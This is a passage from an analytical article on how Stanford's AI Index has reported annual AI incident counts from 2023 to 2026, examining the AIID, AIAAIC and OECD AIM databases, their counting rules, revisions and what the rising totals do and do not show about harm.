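# How Stanford's AI Index has reported AI incident counts, 2023 to 2026

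## What are the AI Index and the incident databases it draws on?

The AI Index is an annual report on the state of artificial intelligence, with chapters on topics including research, technical performance, the economy, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. It first appeared in 2017 and is now published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Every edition from 2023 to 2026 has included a figure for AI incidents, which are, roughly, events in which an AI system allegedly did harm. The 2023 edition reported a 26-fold rise in incidents between 2012 and 2021. That figure came from the AIAAIC Repository, though people often mistakenly credit it to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a separate collection with a narrower scope. The AI Index switched to AIID in its 2024 edition. In 2026 it added the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which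 belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries.

AIID and AIAAIC are easy to confuse. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the AI Index series, which uses AIID's numbers, but the word "controversies" in its title comes from AIAAIC's name, where it is the final C.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes the AI Index as an independent initiative at HAI. It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-term Stanford project on the technology's effects, and is written for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. HAI compiles its headline incident counts from the records of other organisations, which find the events, decide which ones qualify and date them. What the counts mean therefore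 depends on those organisations' editorial rules.

### How the three databases choose their entries

Charlie Pownall founded AIAAIC in 2019, according to a notice on beSpacific, a blog for researchers. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as a private project on the reputational risks of AI that began that June and later became an open, public-interest one. The acronym stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, and the database can include systems that are not strictly AI and events that injured no one. According to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC gives priority to cases of demonstrable harm and to cases where a system's real or perceived opacity fed a backlash. A secretive scoring system that angered people could presumably qualify without demonstrable harm. AIAAIC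 reviews each submission against criteria in a user guide.

In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls starting work on AIID in late 2018, with aviation's archives of past accidents as the model. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, helped at first. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) dates the database's public launch to November 2020. The Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor co-founded for the purpose, now runs it.

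The first entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) came largely from Google searches. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* describes how a research assistant took key words from two existing lists of links, ran a series of searches and read whatever looked relevant in the first three pages of results. No law requires anyone to report to AIID, so its editors ask users to treat the collection as a sample of "public incidents", meaning those covered in the popular or research press. AIID names only two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with contributing 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named person on the list.

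To get into AIID as an incident, an event has to be an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The current rulebook, by Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, spells out the parts:

- *Near harm* means that something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't.
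- *Implicates* calls for a but-for test: would this harm probably have happened in much the same way without the AI? The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one.
- *Alleged* means that AIID records public allegations and does not rule on each one. Editors signal this with words like "reportedly" in the titles.

Risks that have not yet produced an event are categorized separately as "issues". For example, a made-up legal citation is an incident if it appears in a court filing, but is normally an issue or an ordinary product error if a lawyer catches it in a private draft.

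Software selects the entries in AIM. The OECD project entered its first phase in 2023, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the pipeline in use since November 2024. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same occurrence into "events" and passes on those with AI-related tags. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. Finally, a model compares the event with the ten most similar entries already in AIM and either merges it with one of them or creates a new entry.

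The OECD uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It uses "hazard" for something that could plausibly lead to such harm. A near miss that AIID files as an incident would therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

The two methods produce collections of very different sizes. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM. In early December 2026, the OECD monitor's live page showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Index chapter that carries the counts, keeps AIID as the primary source on the grounds that its records are reliable and stable. HAI concedes that, with human editing, additions come slowly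 and coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile cases.

### From news story to annual total

In AIID's Incident 860, an AI camera allegedly misidentified a Dutch motorist as using a mobile phone, and the motorist was fined €380. Under the current rules, such an event enters the database when someone submits an article about it, which is added as a *report* with its own author, text and publication date. An editor then checks whether there is a specific event, whether the AI passes the but-for test, whether the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether AIID already has the event. Incident 860 seems to meet the first three criteria easily, since one motorist was fined because of one camera's reading. AIID does not itself determine whether the camera was wrong.

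If the event is new, the editor gives it its own incident number. If it is already in the database, the editor attaches the article to the existing number, and does the same with a second newspaper's version, a later lawsuit or a regulator's findings. This grouping makes the incident total much smaller than the number of reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives totals of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

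Editors then date the incident, following an order of preference set out by Atherton and McGregor. The date of the harmful event comes first, followed by the date of the first harm in a drawn-out episode, then that of the earliest event in a bounded series. If editors can't establish any of these, they use the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, then that of the first public report, and as a last resort the publication date of the article they are working from. Incident 860 is dated 31 October 2023.

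HAI does not state outright which year's total an incident joins, but it must be the year of AIID's incident date, not the year an editor created the entry. For most entries the incident date is the date of the event, and for some it is one of the fallbacks. HAI's wording is a little misleading here, because the 2026 chapter counts 362 incidents as "reported" in 2025, which sounds like the year the reports came in. But HAI's chart starts in 2012, before AIID existed and anyone could have entered anything. HAI also warns that the totals for past years keep changing, as they would if newly added old events counted in the years they happened.

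The same reasoning applies to the 26-fold figure, which has a 2012 baseline but comes from a repository that started in 2019. AIAAIC's website lists entries under the year someone added them, according to the page text quoted in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*. Tallying that list would therefore produce a different series.

### What counts as one incident

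Every annual total depends on the assumption that incidents can be counted. Paeth and colleagues, who all work in incident reporting, openly acknowledge that this assumption often causes problems.

Their main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The incident has no clear start, because it is unclear when the faulty algorithmic components came into use, and no clear end, because of the damage to the families. AIID records it as a single incident, Incident 101. One could equally count the harm to each family as a separate incident, and Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of doing so. Counted that way, this scandal would account for more incidents than everything else in the database.

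Repeated failures of one system raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. AIID has separate entries for individual accidents involving the same models of Tesla, including a multi-car pile-up in a tunnel after sudden braking. But it also has a single entry, Incident 711, for a US regulator opening a new investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Public reports often group such crashes together without the details an editor would need to separate them. So a crash can add one to the total or a small fraction of one, depending on how a journalist or an agency reported it. Deepfake entries vary in the same way. In the winter of 2024–25, AIID's editors gave one incident number to the finding that AI-generated intimate images had reportedly targeted at least one in six US congresswomen, and another to the case of a single politician in Northern Ireland.

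McGregor, Paeth and Lam anticipated this problem in 2022 and proposed recording repeats as incident *variants*. A variant is a further event with the same system, the same causes and similar harms as an incident already in the database. Their example was a facial recognition system at a checkpoint. If people reported every misidentification and each needed its own record, the editors would be overwhelmed. Variants can instead be listed under the first incident, with identifiers made up of the incident's number, a point and the variant's number. A count of top-level incident numbers leaves them out, so a chatbot with millions of users can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way and still appear as one incident.

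Atherton and McGregor also let editors create a new incident instead of a variant when grouping events together would hide distinct actors, places or institutional responses. For a disinformation campaign, they allow one record for the whole operation and another for a single episode within it, if both are useful to people searching the database. They warn against creating a record for every post or target.

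AIM errs in the other direction. Its pipeline adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a serious incident can go on for months or years, through follow-ups, analysis and court cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* concludes that the short window probably splits single incidents across several entries. For example, a story about a lawsuit, which an AIID editor would attach to the original incident, could well add one to AIM's count.

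### Late entries

Incident 860 happened in October 2023, but AIID's editors added it more than a year later. It appears in the list of new incidents for December 2024 and January 2025 that Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, published. The list has 58 entries, and seven of them carry dates before 2024:

| AIID number | Alleged event | Incident date |
|---|---|---|
| 894 | Canadian landlords coordinated rents through YieldStar software | 1 January 2017 |
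| 908 | Deepfake images of an Australian teacher and 25 others | 15 July 2020 |
| 903 | Deepfake pornography of a Northern Ireland politician before an election | 15 April 2022 |
| 911 | Real-time deepfakes in romance scams | 1 May 2022 |
| 904 | Deepfake of a campaigner against image-based abuse | 21 October 2022 |
| 860 | Camera misidentified a Dutch motorist as using a phone | 31 October 2023 |
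| 879 | Deepfake of a US congressman on military support for Taiwan's ruling party | 29 December 2023 |

Each of these raised the total for a year that was already over. Two of them belong to 2023, and the AI Index had already published its count of 123 for that year. The rent-setting case was added almost eight years after its listed date of 1 January, which looks like a placeholder used because the exact start was unknown.

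Atherton's account suggests two reasons for the delay. AIID had a backlog of submitted reports, much of which the editors had cleared by around November 2024. They then had more time to look for older incidents they had missed. The newest year in any snapshot has had the least time to collect late entries, so its total has the most room to grow. Totals can also shrink, though probably less often. Editors merge records that turn out to describe the same event, and they may reclassify or remove an incident when later reporting undercuts the claim that AI was involved.

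## What has each edition reported, and can the figures be compared?

The totals for past years keep changing, so each headline figure in the AI Index applies only to the snapshot that HAI used. The editions also differ in their databases, baselines and caveats.

| | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | AIAAIC Repository | AIID | AIID | AIID, with a second chart from AIM |
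| Years charted | 2012–2021 | 2012–2023 | 2012–2024 | 2012–2025 |
| Latest annual count | 260 | 123 | 233 | 362 |
| Stated comparison | 26 times the 2012 figure | Up 32.3% on 2022; over twentyfold since 2013 | Up 56.4% on 2023 | Up from 233 in 2024 |
| Main caveats | Slow vetting; older incidents may be underreported | Earlier incidents may be underreported | Many incidents go unreported; no agreed definition; past totals change | Slow additions; tilt towards English-language media and high-profile cases; past totals change |
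| Prominence | Fifth of ten report-wide takeaways | Eighth of nine chapter highlights | Second of ten chapter highlights | In the sixth of 15 report-wide takeaways and the first of eight chapter highlights |

In *Technical AI Ethics*, a chapter of the 2023 edition, Ngo (2023) charted AIAAIC's entries from 2012 to 2021 but printed a number only for 2021, which was 260. Ngo left out 2022 because AIAAIC vets submissions at length before fully adding them.

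The takeaways at the front of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) lack that care. HAI wrote that incidents had "increased 26 times since 2012", without giving an end year, and cited two examples from 2022: a deepfake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, surrendering, and US prisons' use of call-monitoring technology on inmates. Both examples fall outside the count, according to Ngo's dates. In 2024, HAI again used an example from outside the count, citing sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 when the count ended in December 2023.

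The incident count has remained prominent. The rise from 233 to 362 is among the takeaways at the front of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), and the bar chart is one of ten on the edition's web page, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The caveats appear mostly in the chapters' text and footnotes. For example, Stanford HAI's web version of the 2025 chapter highlights includes the 233 incidents and the 56.4% increase but no warning about unreported incidents or changing totals.

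The second chart in the 2026 edition comes from AIM, the OECD's automated monitor. Stanford HAI gives a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month moving average of 326. These are monthly figures, whereas AIID's 362 covers a whole year. At 326 a month, AIM would record about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times AIID's total (derived). HAI's link to the monitor selects only incidents, so hazards do not explain the gap. HAI uses AIM to support the direction of the trend but keeps AIID as its main source, partly for its "stable incident records". In the next footnote, HAI warns that past totals keep changing. Both statements can be true, because new records can change a year's total without altering existing ones.

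### From "misuse" to harm

HAI has also changed its description of what it counts. In 2023 it described AIAAIC as tracking "the ethical misuse of AI". It applied nearly the same phrase to AIID in 2024 and repeated it in 2025. The phrase is an odd fit for AIID, whose definition does not require misuse. HAI's own examples were autonomous cars killing pedestrians and facial recognition leading to wrongful arrests, and a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian may simply have malfunctioned.

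In 2026 Stanford HAI switched to describing incidents as "documented cases where AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm". This wording is much closer to AIID's rule but leaves out "alleged", which makes the 362 harms and near harms sound established.

The 2025 highlight also wrongly refers to "reports" in its heading, "The number of AI incident reports continues to increase". The figure beneath it, 233, is the number of incidents, while AIID uses "reports" to mean articles.

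Our World in Data repeats some of this confusion. Its page for the 2025 edition's figures uses the "misuse" wording and illustrates AIID's numbers with the Zelenskyy deepfake and the prison calls, which HAI had taken from AIAAIC in 2023. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which replaced that data, uses the newer definition in its notes.

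### The change of database

The headline counts are 260, 123, 233 and 362. The first, for 2021, comes from AIAAIC and the second, for 2023, from AIID, so the drop between them doesn't show that incidents fell. HAI's AIAAIC series stops in 2021, and Stanford HAI describes AIID's count as rising every year. The stated 32.3% rise to 123 implies 93 incidents in 2022 (derived).

The apparent drop comes from the change of source. According to Stanford HAI, AIID's annual totals stayed under 100 until 2022. AIAAIC's count of 260 for 2021 is therefore more than 2.6 times AIID's count for that year (derived).

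AIAAIC's wider scope is probably the main reason. The examples Ngo picked from it include Intel's work on a system to identify students' emotions on Zoom, and the launch of the image generator Midjourney, which drew criticism over copyright, artists' jobs and privacy. Both were controversial, but neither was a single event that injured someone. Under the current rules, an AIID editor might well file them as issues rather than incidents.

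Timing probably widened the gap too. AIAAIC had more than a year to collect late entries for 2021 before the 2023 edition came out in April 2023. Since moving to AIID, HAI has reported on the year that has just ended, so its newest figure is more up to date than Ngo's was, but also more provisional.

In the 2024 chapter's discussion of incidents, HAI gave no reason for the switch and mentioned AIAAIC only in a footnote, as "another database of AI incidents". The AIAAIC and AIID charts both cover 2012 to 2021, so HAI could have printed them side by side to show readers how much the incident count depends on the source.

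### Small baselines

A 26-fold rise to 260 incidents in 2021 implies that AIAAIC had only 10 for 2012 (derived). If its editors found three more from 2012, the baseline would be 13 and the rise would be 20-fold. They would then have to find another 78 incidents from 2021 to make the rise 26-fold again.

Late entries for 2012 are quite plausible. AIAAIC started in 2019, so somebody looked up or remembered each of its 2012 incidents at least seven years later. Ngo accepts that older incidents may be underreported. If AIAAIC had recorded half of the qualifying events of 2012 and all of those of 2021, the true multiple would be 13.

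The 2024 edition's baseline is smaller still. If 123 is more than twenty times the 2013 figure, AIID had at most six incidents for 2013 (derived). This fits an independent tally by Surfshark, a privacy software company, based on AIID data it downloaded in June 2023. Surfshark's *The start of this decade marks a sharp rise in AI incidents* (2023) gives 18 incidents from 2010 until 2014, or about five a year.

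If the 2013 figure was six, a single late entry for that year would cut the multiple from 20.5 to 17.6, and "over twentyfold" would no longer be true. Three late entries would raise the 2013 figure to nine and cut the multiple to 13.7. Late entries for 2023 would raise the multiple, but it would take about twenty of them to offset one for 2013.

Year-on-year percentages are much less sensitive than long-run multiples to small changes in the starting count. Three more incidents in 2022 would have reduced the 32.3% rise to 28%. HAI gave no long-run multiple for the 2025 and 2026 counts, which was an improvement.

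### How 123 became 149

Stanford HAI reported that the 233 incidents of 2024 were a 56.4% increase on 2023. That implies 149 incidents in 2023, but a year earlier HAI had put the figure at 123. AIID's total for 2023 had therefore grown by 26, or 21%, between the two snapshots. The 149 appears in neither the highlight nor the footnote on changing totals. A reader who compared the two headline counts, 123 and 233, would calculate a rise of 89%.

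Most of the extra 26 incidents were probably in the backlog that Atherton described. AIID's editors cleared much of that backlog after HAI published the figure of 123 and before it published the figure of 233.

Surfshark's second study of AIID, *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024), shows how misleading a snapshot taken soon after the end of the year can be. Surfshark took its data on 16 January 2024 and counted 54 incidents in the first quarter of 2023, 33 in the second, 14 in the third and 22 in the fourth. These add up to 123, the same as HAI's figure, although Surfshark gives an annual total of 121. HAI may well have taken its snapshot about as soon after the end of the year.

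Surfshark suggested that the drop in the second half of the year came from companies starting to take measures against incidents. The drop may also have occurred because AIID's editors had not yet processed many of the later incidents. The total later rose by 26, so the data was far from complete.

Still, those additions cannot account for the whole drop. Even if all 26 belonged to the second half, that half would have had 62 incidents, against 87 in the first (derived). Lag should also affect the newest quarter most, yet the fourth quarter had more incidents than the third. An unusual start to 2023 may explain part of the drop. Surfshark noted an upsurge around then, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, and OpenAI was involved in over a quarter of the year's incidents. The safeguards explanation looks weak because the first count for 2024 was 233, so any effect large enough to cut incidents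 by more than half in late 2023 had apparently disappeared within a year.

### The repeated 233

HAI's 2026 edition again used 233 as the figure for 2024, reporting a rise from 233 incidents to 362. By early July 2025, however, AIID's total for 2024 had already risen to 265, according to a tally in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National (*When AI goes wrong*, 2025). Some of the growth probably dates from that spring, because the AI Incident Database (2025) reported adding almost a hundred incidents in February and March, including some from previous years that its editors had missed.

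HAI is far more likely to have carried 233 over from the 2025 edition than to have updated the figure. For an updated count to be 233, AIID would have had to lose a net 32 incidents after July and return to exactly its old total. The National's article does not explain how it dated incidents, so it may have assigned them to years differently, but it would be surprising for that to have such a large effect. The 2026 chart does not show whether the figure was updated, because HAI again printed a number on only the last bar. Our World in Data's notes to the series repeat the general warning about revisions and do not mention 2024.

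HAI does not state a percentage rise for 2025, but 362 is 55% more than 233 and 37% more than 265. The 37% is probably a little too high, because AIID is likely to have added more incidents from 2024 between July 2025 and HAI's count.

So the AI Index's annual growth rates, two stated and one implied, do not all measure the same thing. The 32.3% and the 56.4% each compare two years within one snapshot. The 55% compares a first count with the previous year's first count. The table separates the two methods:

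| Change | Against the previous year's revised total | Against the previous year's first count |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 32.3% (stated) | No AIID first count for 2022 in the AI Index |
| 2023 to 2024 | 56.4% (stated) | 89% (derived) |
| 2024 to 2025 | About 37% or less (derived) | 55% (derived) |

When either method is applied consistently, percentage growth was lower in 2025 than in 2024, although the rates HAI presents suggest that growth sped up in 2024 and then stayed about the same. In absolute terms, the first counts rose more in 2025 (by 129) than in 2024 (by 110).

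Using the revised total understates growth, because the older year has had about twelve more months to collect late entries. Using first counts avoids this, but only if the editors are equally up to date each time. In 2024 they were more up to date than before, having just worked through much of the backlog, so the 89% figure probably overstates the rise. The 55% figure should be less affected, since both of its counts came after that work.

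The figure of 362 for 2025 is also a first count. TechRound (2026) reported a tally of 346 incidents for 2025 by the news site Cybernews, possibly from a slightly earlier snapshot. The 2024 total grew by 14% between HAI's first count and July 2025, and the 2023 total grew by 21% between editions. Similar growth would bring the 2025 total to roughly 410 to 440.

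## Does the rising count show that AI is causing more harm?

Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index attributed the rise in incidents to wider use of AI and greater awareness of its misuse, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Wider use probably means more harm in total, whereas greater awareness could raise the count without any additional harm. The incidents section of the *AI Index Report 2026* gives no cause for the latest increase.

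Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, distinguish three influences on an incident count: how much AI is in use (exposure), how often that use causes harm, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. As a formula:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm enters the database

Suppose that use rises by 50%, harm per use stays the same and the chance of a harm entering the database rises by 4%. The count then rises by 56% (1.5 × 1 × 1.04 = 1.56), almost exactly the growth HAI stated for 2024. But quite different changes would produce the same figure:

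| Use | Harm per use | Chance of entering the database | Recorded incidents | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up 50% | Unchanged | Up 4% | Up 56% | Up 50% |
| Tripled | Halved | Up 4% | Up 56% | Up 50% |
| Unchanged | Up 50% | Up 4% | Up 56% | Up 50% |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 56% | Up 56% | Unchanged |

Total harm, meaning the number of harmful events, is the product of the first two factors. The count tracks total harm only if the chance of a harm entering the database stays about the same. Learning anything about harm per use also requires a figure for exposure. The formula omits severity because every incident counts as one.

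### Checking AIID against mandatory crash reports

Abraham and colleagues borrowed their approach from disease surveillance, where officials must act on late and incomplete case numbers. They sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phase depends on how high the count is by that type's own standards and whether it is rising.

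To check whether AIID's data alone can identify the right phase, Abraham and colleagues looked at driverless cars. California requires every company that tests these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days, so the state has a record that doesn't depend on journalists. The researchers classified each month twice, once from AIID's incidents and once from the state's collision reports.

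The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7), or 0.062. The monthly counts also barely correlated (r = 0.123). Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a statistically significant correlation.

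The test was somewhat unfair to AIID because the database had no driverless-car incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while California had at least one collision in every month, so those months could never match. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months (derived), which is still poor. The two sources also cover somewhat different cars, since AIID's incidents include a few from outside California and some Teslas under human supervision. The paper's dates also contain a small error, as January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, not 85.

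For driverless cars, the field with the best independent data, AIID's count was almost no help in identifying when collisions were becoming more frequent. However, its annual total for all of AI may well track harm better than monthly counts of four incidents or fewer.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should read the individual reports and combine them with what they know about the industry. From AIID's entries, they picked out Waymo's first recorded collision in California in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. These look like real turning points, but Abraham and colleagues already had the state's data, so this was not a blind test.

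They also studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. There is no official record of deepfakes to compare with AIID's count, so they adjusted the count for public attention, using Google searches for "deepfake", and for exposure. They estimated exposure from the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs, giving older stars less weight. The adjusted count rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for all 43 remaining months. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

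That is some evidence that deepfake incidents grew faster than use and attention can explain. The March 2022 shift survived changes to the model's settings. But GitHub stars probably reflect programmers' interest better than the number of fakes people make, because many people make them with commercial apps. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, which can't be right, because both came out in 2023. Their label for the later period, "endemic and unmitigated", was partly a judgement. Their six-phase rules gave "endemic and mitigated", but they overrode that result because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced deepfake harm at a structural level.

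### Estimating use and harm separately

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a companion paper from an overlapping team, proposes narrower questions. An analyst picks one type of harm, estimates both the harm and the exposure in two periods, and compares how fast they grew. There are four main outcomes:

- *Escalating*: harm per use is rising, and exposure is not falling.
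- *Mitigating*: exposure is rising, but harm per use is not.
- *Concentrating*: exposure is falling, but harm per use is not.
- *Receding*: harm per use is falling, and exposure is not rising.

If the data can't support an estimate, the answer is "unclassifiable". That was the result for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and for deepfake scams. Two other cases came out as "mitigating":

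| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car crashes reported to the US regulator | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times |
| Miles driven (estimate) | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 times |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | 0.58 times |
| US chatbot conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
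| Share of conversations with such a response (derived) | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

In both cases total harm rose while harm per use fell. The driverless-car result is fairly reliable because companies have to report the crashes. The 2025 mileage is a rough extrapolation, but the crash rate would have fallen even if the true figure were only 110 million miles (derived).

The chatbot result is much less certain. It relies on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT, including how often different models gave undesirable responses, and on the assumption that these figures hold for every other chatbot. When the analysts simulated the uncertainty in their estimates, "mitigating" had a probability of only 58.6%.

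A search of AIID for the chatbot problem found two incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025, a sixfold rise, compared with an estimated 1.7-fold rise in harmful responses. The two rises are not strictly comparable, because the incident numbers are small and the database mostly records the cases with the worst outcomes. Only six of the twelve incidents in 2025 concerned individual people. The others were safety tests and broader stories about chatbots, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Entries like these can multiply when a subject is in the news.

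### The missing denominator

A rate of harm is the number of harms divided by the number of opportunities for harm, and for most kinds of AI, nobody knows the second number. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Driverless cars are the exception, because companies log their miles. In recruitment, by contrast, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but employers don't have to disclose how many decisions AI influences.

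Even with perfect records, someone would have to choose what to divide the number of harmful events by to get a rate. Santoro gives three candidates for health care: every output an AI system produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. A hypothetical hospital with ten harmful events in a year, 100,000 AI outputs, 5,000 AI-assisted decisions and 1,000 encounters would have a rate of 0.1 per thousand outputs, 2 per thousand decisions or 10 per thousand encounters.

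The choice of denominator can affect the trend as well as the level. If the hospital's software produced twice as many outputs per patient the next year, with the same number of patients and harms, the rate per output would halve and the rate per encounter would not change. A software vendor could truthfully report a big improvement even though patients were harmed as often as before. Santoro also points out that a rate can't establish that AI caused the harm, which would require a comparison with care given without AI.

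The AI Index's total is even harder to convert into a rate. The 362 incidents in 2025 involve chatbots, deepfakes and many other systems, and their use is measured in units that can't be added together, such as miles, conversations and videos. A meaningful rate is therefore possible only for one kind of system at a time.

### Evidence that part of the rise is real

Reported driverless-car crashes nearly doubled in 2025, even though the cars became safer per mile. Companies must report these crashes whether or not journalists cover them, so media attention can't explain the increase, which is real. The total matters more than the rate to the people in the crashes and to the emergency services and courts that deal with the results. Some of the crashes may have replaced others that human drivers would have caused, so the net effect on road safety could still be positive.

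Stanford HAI also ran a survey of organisations with the consultancy McKinsey, which does not depend on news coverage. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among that 8%, the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the proportion with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. This suggests that affected organisations had more incidents each, or became better at spotting them. The evidence is modest, since it comes from a small fraction of respondents and relies on what they chose to disclose, but it shows a rise, as the AIID count does.

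The true number of harms is also far higher than any database's total. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton says that journalists cover only some incidents and that contributors submit only some of those to AIID. The article also cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That hourly figure is more than four times the total number of incidents AIID had collected by the spring of 2026.

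However, undercounting means that there is more harm than AIID records, which doesn't show whether harm is increasing. If AIID had captured 1% of harms every year, its totals would be a hundred times too low but its growth rate would be correct. If its share had risen from 1% to 1.5% while harm stayed constant, the count would have risen by half. Atherton acknowledges a similar effect, and told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI.

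### Why agreement between AIID and AIM proves less than it seems to

In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI points out that AIID and the OECD's automated monitor, AIM, both show a sharp increase although they track incidents differently. AIM has no backlog for human editors to clear, so faster editing can't explain its rise. AIM is also multilingual, so the trend is less likely to be limited to English-language media.

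But both databases depend mainly on news, which is AIM's only source and makes up most of what people submit to AIID. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 5,866 AIID submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. If newspapers ran twice as many stories about AI going wrong, both databases would probably record more incidents, even if AI went wrong no more often. The two databases therefore don't provide independent evidence of whether harm has increased.

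The OECD is more careful than HAI on this question. It calls its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) a "media discourse monitor" and says on the monitor's live page that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a January conference talk on the project, instead reported that the absolute number was increasing but the rate relative to all AI-related events in the news was stable.

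Neither version supports the idea that harm is coming to dominate AI news. However, the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI. It may have grown because there was more AI to report on, in which case a stable share would fit a real increase in total harm. But if it grew because editors became more interested in AI, a stable share would mostly reflect their attention.

### Changes in the kinds of incident and their severity

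The overall total also combines types of incident that have followed very different trends. Booth reported that AIID incidents involving malicious use of AI, particularly scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Incidents arising from people's interactions with AI, such as delusions that chatbots allegedly encouraged, had also increased. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

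The fall in misinformation doesn't necessarily mean that AI was producing fewer falsehoods, because the classification Booth used puts deliberate disinformation under malicious use, the category that grew most. Late entries could also raise the 2025 figures.

These categories come from the AI Incident Tracker, a tool hosted by MIT that uses a language model to classify every incident in AIID. According to MIT, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused intentionally. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. The share caused by AI lacking capability or robustness fell.

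The number of such failures can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If they had made up 40% of AIID's 233 incidents in 2024 and 30% of its 362 in 2025, their number would have risen from about 93 to about 109. Still, the change in the mix suggests that much of the recent growth comes from people using working AI tools to harm others, and less from AI systems malfunctioning. Shifting news interest could also have contributed to that change. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and describes each theme's rise or fall as a change in its share of media coverage, without equating coverage with harm.

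The total doesn't show whether incidents are getting worse. The €380 camera fine and the Dutch benefits scandal each count as one incident, so total harm could easily be greater in a year with fewer incidents. MIT's tracker rates the severity of each incident across 13 categories of harm, which lets users count only those above a chosen threshold. MIT found that its model's ratings agreed with an expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. But it describes the resulting trends as indicative, because the reports vary in quality and detail and submission is voluntary.

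## How have journalists and policymakers used the figures?

Far more people probably see the AI Index's incident counts in an article or a chart than in the report itself, which ran to about 500 pages in 2024. The wording tends to be stronger there than in the report, and HAI is responsible for some of the stronger wording.

### HAI's web summaries

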